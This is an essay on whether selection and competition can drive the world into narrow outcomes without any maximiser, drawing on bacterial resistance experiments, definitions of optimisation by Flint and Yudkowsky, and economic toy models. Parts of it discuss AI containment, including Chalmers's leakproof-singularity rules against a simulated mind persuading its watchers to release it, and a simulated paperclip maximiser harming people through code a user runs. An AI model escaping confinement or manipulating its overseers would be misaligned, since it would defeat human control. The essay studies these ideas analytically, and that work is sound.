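# Whether competition and interaction can drive the world into narrow outcomes without any maximiser taking part

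## The question and the argument behind it

Some processes end in a small and predictable set of states although none of their parts aims at that end. When a population of bacteria is exposed to an antibiotic, for example, the drug kills most of the cells, and the few that tolerate it divide and fill the space. After some days the population is resistant, though no bacterium aimed at resistance. Evolutionary biologists, economists and students of self-organising systems all know such processes. In each field, they raise the question of how far competition and interaction can narrow what happens when nothing involved is trying to bring the result about.

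Laboratories can film bacteria evolving drug resistance on the MEGA plate of Baym and colleagues. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters* describes the plate as a dish of 120 by 60 centimetres whose regions hold increasing doses of a drug. Once the bacteria have used up the nutrients in one region, only mutants that tolerate the next dose can spread into fresh food. In the run that *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports, the gut bacterium *E. coli* first met ampicillin at twice the lowest dose that stops the ancestral strain from growing, and the dose then rose fivefold at each step. The bacteria reached the region with the highest dose within nine days. The most resistant samples tolerated over 400 times as much ampicillin as the ancestor, and a repeat run reached similar levels.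 The mutations needed no direction, because they commonly arise spontaneously while the cells replicate, as *Exploring molecular mechanisms of aminoglycoside resistance in Escherichia coli MG1655* explains.

The *participants* are the interacting parts of a process, which are bacteria here and could be traders, programs or characters in a story elsewhere. The *state space* is the set of all configurations the system could be in, described in whatever variables the observer has chosen. An outcome is *narrow*, roughly, when the set of end states is small compared with the set of states the system could have started from or ended in. If we describe the plate by how much ampicillin each cell tolerates, the state space contains every possible spread of tolerance across the population, and the experiment ends in a small part of it. How narrow the outcome is depends on the variables. Some of the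 lineages on such plates rely on beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks ampicillin down, and others become resistant without it, so the outcome is narrower in the level of resistance than in how the cells achieve it.

A *maximiser* is a system that compares options by an objective it represents and takes the one it rates highest. A chess program that scores the available moves and plays the best-scoring one is a maximiser. A bacterium that survives ampicillin does so without comparing options. The population becomes more resistant because susceptible bacteria die and resistant ones reproduce, although describing it as if it were maximising resistance may predict its behaviour well.

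Finally, a maximiser might exist only inside a simulation. Suppose a computer game contains a general who compares campaigns and picks the one most likely to win. The general runs on the game's machine and stops when the machine stops. The machine and its program are the general's *host*.

### The argument

These terms are enough to state the argument that gives the question much of its interest:

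1. Only a maximiser can drive the world into a narrow outcome.
2. A maximiser simulated inside a host can drive the outside world only by escaping from the host.
3. Therefore, where the only maximisers are simulated ones, nothing will drive the world into a narrow outcome unless one of them escapes.

A process *drives* the world into an outcome if it brings the world to the same few states from many starting points and despite disturbances. Something *escapes* the host's simulation if it starts to run, or to control resources, outside it. A message that the host sends out as part of its normal work does not count as an escape.

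The argument is valid. If something has driven the world into a narrow outcome, then by premise 1 a maximiser did it. Every maximiser is simulated, by assumption, so by premise 2 this one had escaped. Therefore, if no simulated maximiser has escaped, nothing has driven the world into a narrow outcome.

The conclusion does not follow without premise 1. Even if no simulated maximiser affected anything outside its host, the world could still narrow as the ampicillin plate did, through selection among things that maximise nothing. Guards on the host would not prevent this, because the narrowing would start outside it.

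The conclusion also does not follow without premise 2. The general in the game might draw up a plan that a player prints out and takes to a real ministry, where people act on it. He would then have affected the outside world while remaining a character in a game. Premise 2 assumes an answer to the large question of whether such influence could ever be strong and reliable enough to count as driving.

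The conclusion also holds only if all the maximisers are simulated. A firm that ranks its options by expected profit may be an unsimulated maximiser, as may a person who types requests into the host in pursuit of one fixed goal. Perhaps few people or firms qualify on a strict definition, but on a looser one the condition hardly ever holds, and the argument then supports no conclusion about the actual world even if both premises are true.

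The conclusion is also limited. A world safe from narrow outcomes can still suffer harm, since a disaster can leave it in any of a great many different states. Some narrow outcomes are also welcome, such as a world without smallpox.

The argument is a reconstruction from scattered discussion, and no single author is known to have stated it in this form. The origin of Premise 2 is clearer. In 2009 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a talk about what he called a leakproof singularity. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of the talk, lists his rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (in *The Matrix*, a red pill reveals to the hero that his world is a simulation), allow no external input, and go slow. The rules were meant to stop a superintelligence from breaking out and wreaking havoc. People had to be able to watch the simulation, but the minds inside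 it must not be able to tell how the watchers reacted, because they could use that knowledge to persuade the watchers to let them out. The rules treat persuasion only as a means of escape and don't cover a mind that stays inside and persuades its watchers to do something else. Premise 2 results from treating that omission as a principle.

Chalmers later lost confidence in confinement, and came to hold that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would. *The Singularity*, the paper that grew out of the talk, starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than any person at designing machines could design even better ones. Chalmers's later view is a problem for anyone who relies on confinement, but it does not affect premise 2, since escape is still the event to fear.

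People often rely on Premise 1 without stating it. A related idea appears in *FAQ*, an essay on what its author calls goal agnosticism. A goal-agnostic system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. If it values anything, it values only that a given input leads to a given output, so it has no default incentive to act on the world. The author does not conclude that such a system won't push the world toward any particular outcome, though a reader easily could. The author regards the capabilities of a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons, because people could misuse them.

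A reader who commented on *FAQ* described a danger that does not require anyone to misuse the system on purpose. A powerful system without goals might set off something vast and irreversible that no part of it was aiming for, such as a runaway "grey goo" of self-copying machines. The reply accepted this possibility and classed it as accidental misuse by people. That seems a fair label for the first mistake, but the goo would still not be a maximiser, and a world full of it would be a very narrow outcome. The example is imaginary, so it cannot show that premise 1 is false, but it does show that the premise needs an argument.

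One obvious way to defend premise 1 against the example of the bacteria is to call natural selection itself the maximiser. People often talk this way, and the essay's defender does so in the same discussion, treating natural selection as an "outer optimizer" that works with a sparse and distant reward. But selection does not represent an objective or compare options by it, so calling it a maximiser broadens the term, and this undermines the argument elsewhere. If selection counts as a maximiser, then there are maximisers wherever things compete and copy, hardly any of them are simulated, and the condition in the conclusion fails. A defender may use either the strict or the loose sense, but has to use the same one throughout the argument.

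The other reply is that perhaps mindless processes can narrow one variable in a small, uniform setting built for the purpose, such as the dish, but only a maximiser can do the same to a whole economy or a planet. This reply is much better because it replaces the universal claim in premise 1 with a claim about scale and strength, which no definition can settle.

### Simulators and simulacra

The word "simulated" in premise 2 has had a fairly specific use since September 2022, when the pseudonymous writer janus proposed a new way to think about language models, which are programs that learn from text to predict what comes next. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* briefly restates the proposal. Earlier writers had sorted future AI into agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. A bare language model fits none of these categories, because it continues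 whatever text it is given. One user asked such a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The same model gave both answers, but it was first continuing a text about a question and then a text about a clever machine answering a question.

Janus calls such a model a *simulator* and compares it to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a rock rolling down a hill and a hiker climbing it. The hiker has a goal and the rock doesn't, but the hiker's goal is not a goal of the laws. A simulator is like the laws in that it computes how a situation unfolds. A *simulacrum* is a thing or character within the situation, like the rock or the hiker.

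Text from a language model unfolds one small piece at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, a program picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. In a story, the same rule can produce a page in which a villain plans with some cunning and a next page in which he is ruined.

The argument is about a simulator that can run a maximiser without being one. Such a simulator does not maximise even the accuracy of its own predictions. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone whose job is to predict the text of an old manuscript, and who might phone the librarian at Oxford and ask for it. The model does not search for steps like this, even if it could explain how to make the call. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* adds that a model that has learned from both fact and fiction is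 no more disposed to act on the real world than on a fictional one.

Not everyone accepts the picture of language models as simulators. According to a comment on *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, Habryka replied to janus that the core thesis was wrong, while Turner credited janus with exposing a major oversight in earlier speculation but did not find it useful to think of language models as simulating things. The picture also best fits a model that has learned only to predict, and developers usually train their models further by rewarding some outputs over others. On Astral Codex Ten's reading, the result is still a simulator, which now plays a single character, the helpful assistant. Another reading is that training by reward can turn the whole system into something that pursues ends. If so, the model hosting the simulation may itself be a maximiser, and the argument's condition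 does not cover a maximiser that nobody is simulating.

The comparison with physics also breaks down at the point where premise 2 needs support. No one outside the physical world observes what the hiker does and acts on it, whereas a language model's text goes straight to people and other programs. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difficulty with the paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a machine that would turn everything into paperclips. If a user asks a model for the best way to obtain paperclips and the model takes "best" literally, it may have to simulate such a machine to answer. The simulated machine might then cause harm by answering that the best way is to run a certain piece of code, which a foolish user might run.

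### Three questions that run together

People who disagree about this are often answering different questions. One question is whether narrowing can ever happen without a maximiser. A single clear case would show that it can, and would refute premise 1 as a universal claim. The ampicillin plate is a good candidate.

Showing that narrowing can happen without a maximiser does not establish how common or how strong it is. A process may narrow one variable and leave a hundred others alone. It may work only while somebody keeps the conditions fixed, or need a steady supply of variants that runs out. The defender who says that a dish is not the world is making a claim about degree, and so is the critic who expects competition to push whole societies into narrow outcomes. One more example would not settle their disagreement. Whether the argument's conclusion is a safe guide in practice depends on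 how common and how strong narrowing is.

Narrowing without maximisers may or may not make maximisers more likely to appear later. The question matters because the argument's condition may be true now but become false over time. Selection has produced animals that plan from ancestors that did not. People, for example, have preferences about the world, although they do not single-mindedly maximise the number of their descendants, as the discussion under *FAQ* also points out. Competition could also work against maximisers, because an organism that spends its effort on some fixed end of its own may lose ground to rivals that spend theirs on surviving.

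A similar process might go on inside a host. *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it* considers what happens when a model generates text for a very long time. The essay argues that, at each step, characters that understand their situation and steer the text slightly better will get more of the text to themselves, and that their successors will be better still. A maximiser might then form even though nobody asked for one. This is a prediction about how such a model would behave, and it could fail quite easily, since a model that has learned from human stories has also learned how often schemers fail. Finding out whether narrowing can happen without a maximiser, or how strong it is, would not settle whether a maximiser would form, since the population on the ampicillin plate narrowed a great deal in nine days without producing anything that plans.

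## What makes an outcome narrow

The bacteria on the ampicillin plate ended up in a small part of the range of possible tolerances. "Small" is vague, and so is "reliably", which people often add when they say a process leads somewhere. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines the processes that reliably end in a small set of states, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures how small that set is. Both call their subject optimisation, but a system can satisfy Flint's definition or score highly on Yudkowsky's measure without comparing any options, so neither is a test for maximisers.

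### Flint's definition

Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to evolve towards a *target set* of configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*. It must also keep evolving towards the same target set when something disturbs it on the way.

His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It stores its current estimate in a variable, x. It calculates the slope of (x² − 2)², which equals zero when x is √2, and moves x a small step downhill, repeating this until the slope is almost flat. If somebody overwrites x while the program is running, it continues from the new value and still arrives at √2, though it may need more steps. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if somebody overwrote a variable they depended on.

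Flint takes the basin here to be every number the variable can hold, which is slightly too broad. Starting values between 0.01 and 15 all lead to √2, but from −1 the program goes to −√2, which also makes the expression zero. At exactly 0 the slope is flat, so the program stops at once. With Flint's step size of 0.001, starting at 30 makes each correction overshoot by more than the last, and the estimates diverge. These failures fit Flint's general view that every basin has an edge, and that a living thing pushed over the edge of its basin dies.

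A ball in a valley is an even simpler system. The ball can start anywhere in the valley and will end up at the bottom, which is the target set. A push that changes its position or speed does not change where it ends up, but turning it into a cube would. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, so the system recovers from more kinds of disturbance, but it is also fragile in new ways, because flipping a single bit in the robot's memory may disable the robot.

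Flint treats builders, bricks and blueprint as a single system, and looks at whether it tends towards a finished house even if someone knocks down a wall. This approach doesn't require one thing to optimise another, as we usually assume, so it also covers cases with no builder. A tree grows towards its full size after losing a branch, and may send up a new trunk after someone cuts it down at the base, but no part of the tree optimises the rest. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it isn't part of the tree.

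The ball reaches the same place from all over the valley, though nothing in the valley compares options. The definition therefore needs no optimiser, and premise 1 is false as a claim about every system. This doesn't refute the defender's weaker claim, which is about whole economies and planets. The robot example gives that claim some support, because adding the robot widens the range of disturbances the system can absorb.

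A review posted under Flint's essay points out that the clause about disturbances is redundant. If the system reaches the target from every state in the basin, then a disturbance that leaves it in the basin cannot stop it from getting there. Without the clause, the definition describes an *attractor*, a concept long known to mathematicians who study changing systems. The clause is still useful in practice, because people can often see what happened to an economy after a shock but cannot try every starting state.

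### Yudkowsky's bits

Yudkowsky's measure starts from a ranking of all the states a system could be in. It then takes the share of states that rank at least as high as the one the system reached:

bits = −log₂ (states ranking at least as high ÷ all states)

Suppose there are 1,024 states and the system reaches the best one. Only one state is that good, and halving 1,024 ten times gives 1, so the outcome scores 10 bits. The second-best state would score 9, because two states are at least that good, and the worst would score 0. The score is a base-2 logarithm, which keeps the numbers manageable when good outcomes are very rare. In Yudkowsky's example, one would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

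The measure needs a preference ordering, whereas Flint's definition needs only a target set. A target set can be turned into a crude ordering with two ranks, inside the set and outside it. A full ordering can also handle aims with no natural end, such as increasing a bank balance.

Yudkowsky had minds in view and ordered outcomes by what the mind wants. Bacteria don't want anything, so an observer has to supply the ordering, and an observer who chooses it after seeing the outcome can make any outcome score highly. For example, if someone flips a coin 30 times and then declares the resulting string the best possible one, it scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky's safeguard is that talk of an aim must improve predictions. It doesn't for a coin that always lands heads, because that description already predicts every flip. Talk of optimisation helps when we cannot predict the steps in detail but can still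 predict the narrow outcome.

How narrow an outcome is also depends on what it is compared with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count of states with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen without the action or process in question. An outcome then scores two bits if the default chance of doing at least as well was one in four. The ball in the valley scores many bits for reaching the bottom if the default is that it could be anywhere, but none if the default is that nobody interferes, because it would have rolled there anyway.

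One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing the default is basically the entire problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the score for getting one depends heavily on the surroundings. Choosing a default is harder for processes without a maximiser, because these processes are often the default themselves. If competition is the default, it will never narrow anything relative to that default. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Alex Altair introduces "counterfactual optimisation" for systems that move up or down an ordering by default. For the ampicillin plate, a sensible comparison would be the same bacteria on a plate with no drug.

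### Concentration and steering

Ten people with ten coins each bet one coin at a time on fair tosses, two players to a toss, until one of them has all hundred. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide a hundred coins among ten people, and the game always ends in one of just ten. By a simple count of states, that is a narrowing of nearly 39 bits. But nobody could have named the winner beforehand, and moving a few coins from one player to another halfway through may well change who wins. This is *concentration*. (Neutral drift in biology works in much the same way.)

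Now suppose one of the players, Anna, wins each toss with probability 0.6. She will end up with all the coins in about 98 games out of 100. If someone gives half her coins to the other players before the start, she still wins about 87 games out of 100. This is *steering*, or "driving" in premise 1.

Whether a process steers towards an outcome depends on how we describe the outcome. In the fair game, we can predict that one person will finish with all the coins, but not who it will be. So the game steers towards extreme inequality, but only concentrates with respect to who gets rich. Someone who fears monopoly in general therefore needs different evidence from someone who fears one particular firm.

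Flint's billiard table is a similar case. He says that balls bouncing around a table do not form an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. That is true of their positions, but their speeds all still go to zero even if someone moves a ball.

Yudkowsky's formula measures the size of the set but not whether the result would happen again. Winning a one-in-a-million raffle scores about 20 bits for anyone who wanted to win it, though somebody else will almost certainly win the next draw. Flint's definition covers repeatability but doesn't measure size. A formulation from physics combines the two ideas. In *Analytic Investigations of Random Search Strategies for Parameter Optimization* (1995), a search process counts as successful if nearly any initial probability distribution converges to one concentrated around the target. To claim that a process steers,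 one must therefore show that it leads from a wide range of starting points to a small range of outcomes.

### Cases that pass too easily

Readers of Flint's essay soon found things that meet his definition but that hardly anyone would call optimisation. A metal bar heated at one end is an example. The heat spreads until the temperature is even. This happens from any starting pattern of temperatures that leaves the bar solid, and it happens again if someone holds a match to the middle.

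One proposed repair is to accept only targets that form a natural class, not arbitrary collections of end states. This rules out tricks such as the coin string but not the bar, since an even temperature is a very natural target. What people find natural also depends on what they have seen before. Flint says a satellite isn't an optimising system because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a nudge. But a satellite low enough to be slowed by the thin upper air easily qualifies if the target is wreckage on the ground.

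If someone drops a huge black hole into a galaxy and matter keeps falling in, it seems odd to say that the galaxy now optimises for having a huge black hole in the middle. The most likely reason is that we couldn't easily give the galaxy a different target.

Flint calls this property *retargetability*. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target set but leave it an optimising system. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot carry the ball to the top of the valley, but no change that small will make the ball roll there by itself. A tree is somewhere in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the DNA in all of its cells. The metal bar and the galaxy are far from retargetable. The ampicillin plate is harder to classify, because an experimenter can easily redirect the evolution by using another drug, but that is not a microscopic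 change.

The definition of "narrow" should not require retargetability, because a process that nobody can redirect may still carry the world to a single end. Retargetability is nonetheless a good way to pick out the systems that resemble agents. The review under Flint's essay objects that his definition groups pandemics, runaway global warming and a vacuum collapse in a particle accelerator with dangerous AI, which needs different remedies. The remedies do differ, but a definition should include these cases if we want to know whether the world can narrow without a maximiser.

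Death raises a different problem, because nearly everything that lives ends up dead, from many starting points and despite all efforts, so a living thing seems to be a system that optimises for death. More generally, anything sealed in a box and left alone drifts towards *maximum entropy*, the most disordered condition it can reach. Flint replies that the target set in such cases is not small. The vast majority of ways to arrange the matter in the universe look like a thin, even gas, so the universe drifts from rare arrangements into common ones. He concludes that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimising system. Likewise, there are far more ways to arrange an animal's atoms into something dead than into something alive.

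The reply works only if we count exact arrangements. If we count the conditions that an observer could tell apart, then "even gas" is a single condition and the universe moves towards it from all the others, which would make the universe an extremely strong optimising system. Likewise, only one temperature pattern in the metal bar is even, but almost every way of distributing the bar's energy among its atoms produces it.

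In the most damaging and most artificial case, we add a hundred unrelated switches to any system, with a rule that sets them all to zero after each step. This multiplies the number of possible starting states by 2¹⁰⁰ but leaves the number of end states unchanged. The system gains 100 bits of narrowing even though its original parts behave as before, and a thousand switches would add 1,000 bits.

The suggested fix is to choose the variables beforehand, preferring the simplest set that describes the system. This prevents the worst abuses, but two sensible people may still choose different variables, and there is no guaranteed limit on how much their scores will differ. A score in bits therefore means little on its own and is much more useful for comparing two processes, or two runs of one process, in the same variables.

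### Why exact states cannot narrow

One objection seems at first to defeat Flint's definition. In a closed system with deterministic and reversible laws, each exact state (the position and velocity of every particle) leads to one later state and comes from one earlier state. A thousand different exact states, run forward for an hour, must therefore lead to a thousand different states. If two of them arrived at the same state, running the laws backwards from there would give two different pasts, and the laws would not be reversible. When positions and velocities vary continuously, Liouville's theorem gives the matching result for volumes. A region in the space of exact states may stretch and fold over time, but its volume stays the same.

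*Physics Successfully Implements Lagrange Multiplier Optimization* (2020) contrasts this with a computer, which has to finish in a smaller region than it started in. A closed reversible system cannot do that. Flint describes his optimising systems as physically closed, so nothing satisfies his definition if we apply it to exact states.

The ball stops at the bottom because friction turns the energy of rolling into tiny motions of the molecules in the ground and the air, which heats them. Two balls that started on opposite slopes may come to rest in the same spot, but the molecules around them move differently, and in principle you could still work out from those motions where each ball began. So the range of possible positions for the ball has narrowed, but the range of possible states of the ball and its surroundings together has not. Flint suggests assuming an outside power source, or specifying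 how long the tendency has to last. A power source isn't quite enough, because the system must also have somewhere to release its entropy.

Daniel C (2025), in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, describes three ways to pay for narrowing one part of the world:

- An agent can release waste heat into the surroundings, as the ball does without being an agent.
- It can take the disorder into its own memory. In a famous thought experiment, Maxwell's demon guards a door between two halves of a box of gas and lets molecules through in one direction only. The gas ends up on one side, but the demon has to keep a record of where each molecule came from, and this record fills up its memory.
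- It can use information that it already has. Suppose ten switches are on or off at random and the agent holds a correct list of their settings. It can flip every switch that the list gives as on, which leaves all ten off. Nothing else needs to become more disordered, because the list is enough to restore the switches.

Daniel C writes about agents, but the same entropy accounting applies without one. The bacteria on the plate take in nutrients and give off heat and waste. Thermodynamics therefore doesn't support premise 1, since it only requires that the entropy go somewhere, and a mindless process can export entropy as well as a maximiser can. The minimum energy needed is also small, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit at room temperature.

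The other way out is to describe the world in coarse variables, such as how resistant a population is or how many firms share a market. Each value of a coarse variable covers an enormous number of exact states, so a system can go from many possible values to a few without reducing the number of possible exact states. In a closed system, the final condition has to cover at least as many exact states as all the starting conditions that lead to it, which is why a sealed metal bar can move towards an even temperature but not away from it. An open system can send the excess into its surroundings. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a switch that determines whether the world is saved. People care about the switch's position, so it doesn't matter to them that forcing it into the right one may send a photon of waste heat into space.

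The world can therefore narrow only in some chosen variables, and physics doesn't determine which ones to choose. They may be the variables people care about, in which case the narrowing matters a great deal.

*Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) avoids having to choose large-scale variables first by using a form of entropy that applies to a single state. In the simplest case, as Daniel C explains, this entropy is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the state. A gas with all its particles in one place has low entropy on this measure because a short program can print the repeated coordinates. The method still requires dividing the exact states into small cells and picking a computer to run the program on, though the choice of computer should matter little in realistic cases. The entropy measures how orderly a state is,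 but not whether a process would arrive at the same orderly state again, so it cannot replace a test for steering.

### Formal definitions since 2023

Most of the later work tries to improve on Yudkowsky's formula. An obvious weakness is that the formula uses only ranks, so the score is the same whether the second-best outcome is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. *Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals* (2023) shows why this matters with an example of three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, which are equally likely by default. One action always produces the middle outcome, so its average value is 3. Another produces the worst or the best with equal chances, so its average is 2. Yudkowsky's formula gives the first action about 0.58 bits and the second about 0.79, so the worse action scores higher.

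The same essay lists properties that a better measure should have. For example, the score should rise whenever expected value rises, and it should not change when the values are rescaled. The essay proves that any measure with all six of the properties it states precisely is just expected value in another form. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped to define optimisation as a separate quantity, as Claude Shannon did for information.

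Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the essay also presents, gives up one of the six. It measures the smallest shift in the default probabilities that would produce a result as good as the actual one. An action that changes the world drastically for a small gain scores low, because a smaller shift would have produced an equally good result. This solves the problem of ranks. But the measure needs a numerical value for every outcome, which is even harder to justify than an ordering when the process has no preferences.

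Altair, by contrast, requires less. His *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) separates optimisation from agency and counts balls rolling into basins as optimisation. He admits that one can still choose an ordering to fit whatever path a system followed. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) adds that a bare ordering gives no good way to score a whole history. Without numbers, one can pick out the worst or middle moment but cannot add the moments up. Others think Altair and Flint define optimisation too broadly. The unfinished draft *Robust Constraint* rejects any notion of optimisation that covers a ball rolling downhill, unless someone can show that the notion is useful.

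Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, distinguishes two claims that people easily confuse. It calls a system an "optimising system" if it moves up a given ordering of states, and reserves "optimiser" for cases where the states have some notion of place and we can trace the movement to a particular region. *Order-theoretic optimization*, one of the group's pages, warns against assuming that an optimising system has an optimiser in it. *Defining optimization*, another of its pages, says that there is still no accepted formal definition, and accepts simple attractors as a dull kind of optimisation. It also notes that in many physical systems every path eventually spreads out over the available states, so optimisation can be temporary. A claim that some process narrows the world should therefore specify a length of time, as well as the variables and the range of starting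 points.

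## What makes something a maximiser

The ball that rolls to the bottom of its valley reaches a narrow outcome without comparing any options. A defender of premise 1 could reply that the ball is a maximiser in a sense, because it moves as though it wanted to be as low as possible. Whether this reply works depends on what we require of a maximiser, and it is easy to choose a definition so loose that everything qualifies.

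### Everything maximises something

Take a stone lying in a field, and a function that gives 1 to lying exactly there and 0 to everything else. The stone gets the highest possible score. The same trick works for a system that does different things in different situations. If π(s) is what the system does in situation s, we can define

u(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 for any other action a.

The system now maximises u in every situation, whatever it does. Even something that acts at random maximises a function of this kind, which we can write down once we have a record of what it did.

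If that were enough, premise 1 would be true but useless, since the bacteria on the ampicillin plate and the plate itself would all be maximisers. The function doesn't help with prediction either, because we have to know what the system does before we can write the function down. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a similarly useless object, his "lost sock center", which is the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it has no use like helping us work out when a lorry will tip over.

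Economists ask for a little more. In the Big Biology podcast interview *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, the philosopher Samir Okasha explains that an economist's rational agent is anything that chooses consistently enough to behave as if it were maximising some function. It need not have a mind. Someone who takes an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum and a plum over an apple fails this requirement, because no ranking of the three fruits fits those choices. But the choices become consistent if we treat "an apple when the alternative is a pear" and "an apple when the alternative is a plum" as different options. Consistency therefore rules something out only if we decide beforehand which options count as the same.

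A simple function that fits a thing's behaviour makes it an as-if maximiser at most. Requiring simplicity would exclude the function for the stone, but not the one for the ball, which minimises its height. To tell whether something is more than an as-if maximiser, we have to look at the mechanism inside it or at what it does when its circumstances change.

### The bottle cap

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan makes the best-known argument for looking inside a system to judge whether it is an optimiser. He rejects the idea that a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. By that definition, a bottle cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would evaporate or spill. But the cap is only a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay in.

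One could exclude the cap because it is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser. Filan therefore adds the example of his own liver, which has no such easy description. Without it he would die and stop earning, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. By the same test, his liver optimises his bank balance, which is absurd.

The test also excludes things that do optimise, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a navigator steers a ship into port, but an equally good deputy would have taken over if she had been absent or had started to steer at random. The ship would have arrived either way, so the test doesn't count the navigator as optimising.

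Filan concludes that a definition should refer to the algorithm a system runs. Ideally, one could then read a program and tell whether it optimises before running it. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced such a definition.

A reader of the essay preferred to judge by behaviour and imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. In ordinary handling, it would be indistinguishable from a normal cap, but it would behave differently if somebody tried to pull it off with pliers. This approach gives the same answer as Filan's for ordinary caps, but a different one for things such as plants, which cope with many disturbances but, as far as anyone can see, don't search through options.

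### Five bakers

Most participants in an economy or an ecosystem fall somewhere between a bottle cap, which doesn't maximise anything, and a superintelligence. Suppose five villages each have one baker. In every village, people buy 100 − 20p loaves a day when the price is p pounds, so they buy 40 at £3 and none at £5. A loaf costs £1 to make. Each baker's daily profit is (p − 1)(100 − 20p), which peaks at £80 when the price is £3. Now suppose the cost of making a loaf doubles to £2.

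| Baker | Price and daily profit at a cost of £1 | Price and daily profit at a cost of £2 |
|---|---|---|
| *Fixed rule-follower*: charges three times the cost | £3, profit £80 | £6, no sales |
| *Random actor under constraints*: picks any price between the cost and £5 | £1 to £5, profit £53 on average | £2 to £5, profit £30 on average |
| *Satisficer*: keeps any price that brings in £40 a day | £3, profit £80 | £3, profit £40 |
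| *Local improver*: moves the price by 10p and keeps the change if profit rises | £3, profit £80 | £3.50 after five changes, profit £45 |
| *Planner*: works out the profit at every price and picks the best | £3, profit £80 | £3.50 at once, profit £45 |

Before the cost rises, four of the five bakers charge the profit-maximising price, so an observer who saw only their prices could not tell them apart. The satisficer happened to start at £3 and would have been just as content with £2. The random baker earns two-thirds of the maximum on average at either cost, simply because she never sells at a loss or asks more than anyone will pay. Economists have studied artificial traders like her, called zero-intelligence traders.

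The local improver and the planner end at the same price, so we need a different change to tell them apart. If the cost goes back to £1 and a school offers to buy 200 loaves a day at £1.60 or less, a baker who charged everyone £1.60 would make about £161 a day. The planner sees this and switches. The local improver tries £2.90, earns slightly less than at £3, and goes back.

If a maximiser has to compare options by an objective it represents and take the best, the planner is one, and the rule-follower and the random baker are not. The satisficer isn't one either, because she checks a price against a threshold without considering whether another would be better. The local improver is the borderline case. She compares prices by profit and takes the better one, but only two at a time, so it seems fair to call her a maximiser over just those two prices. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is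 harder to classify. It moves much as a local improver would, but it has nothing like a list of prices, only chemistry that makes it turn less often while the sugar is increasing.

Authors define "maximiser" differently partly because they use the word for different purposes. An economist who wants to predict choices can apply it to any of the bakers whose choices are consistent. Someone who worries about a machine that schemes will want to reserve it for the planner. One reader of Filan's essay rejected the distinction altogether. He compared bacteria with the bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which also grow, move along a gradient, divide and disappear. On his view, we call something an agent or an optimiser only while we don't understand how it works. Filan replied with the example of UCB, an algorithm that chooses among options with unknown payoffs, such as a row of slot machines. He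 said he could understand it down to the physics and it would still seem to him to optimise. This is a good reply, because knowing how the planner calculates doesn't make us doubt that she compares prices.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) traces part of the disagreement to two kinds of process that are both called optimisation. A *selection* process tries many options, gets a score for each, and outputs one, as a computer program does when it searches for a good design by generating and testing candidates. A *control* process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies a single path, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

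Demski's distinction affects how we measure narrowness. The design program has a set of candidates, so we can count how many are as good as the one it chose. The missile's other paths are hypothetical, so we have to decide which ones to count. The missile also need not contain a statement of its goal, so we may have to infer one.

Demski ranks controllers, with the bottle cap at the bottom because it has no sensors and nothing to move. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Plants are like very complicated thermostats, but with no written target that we can find. A guided missile may add a simple model of where its target is. A chess program is at the top. It can't take back moves in the real game, so it searches through imaginary games before it moves, which means it contains a selection process.

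Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. This definition includes chess programs but not plants. Demski thinks that things start to resemble agents somewhere below the level of a chess program, and that the definition leaves out some powerful systems. A controller that does no internal search wouldn't plan to deceive anyone, but it might still push hard towards an outcome nobody wanted.

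Demski says the distinction between selection and control is not sharp. He considers defining selection as cases where only the final result matters, and control as cases where every step counts. But in natural selection, one of his main examples of selection, the steps count too, because each organism that fails a trial really dies. He also suggests that the terms may describe two ways of analysing a system, and that understanding a chess program requires both.

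The thermostat is the important case for premise 1 because it steers without comparing options. It brings a room to the same temperature from many starting points, even with windows open. Thermostats are weak, as a defender can point out, but the idea of control without search puts no limit on how strong that control can be, and plants, for example, have covered much of the land.

### Executing adaptations

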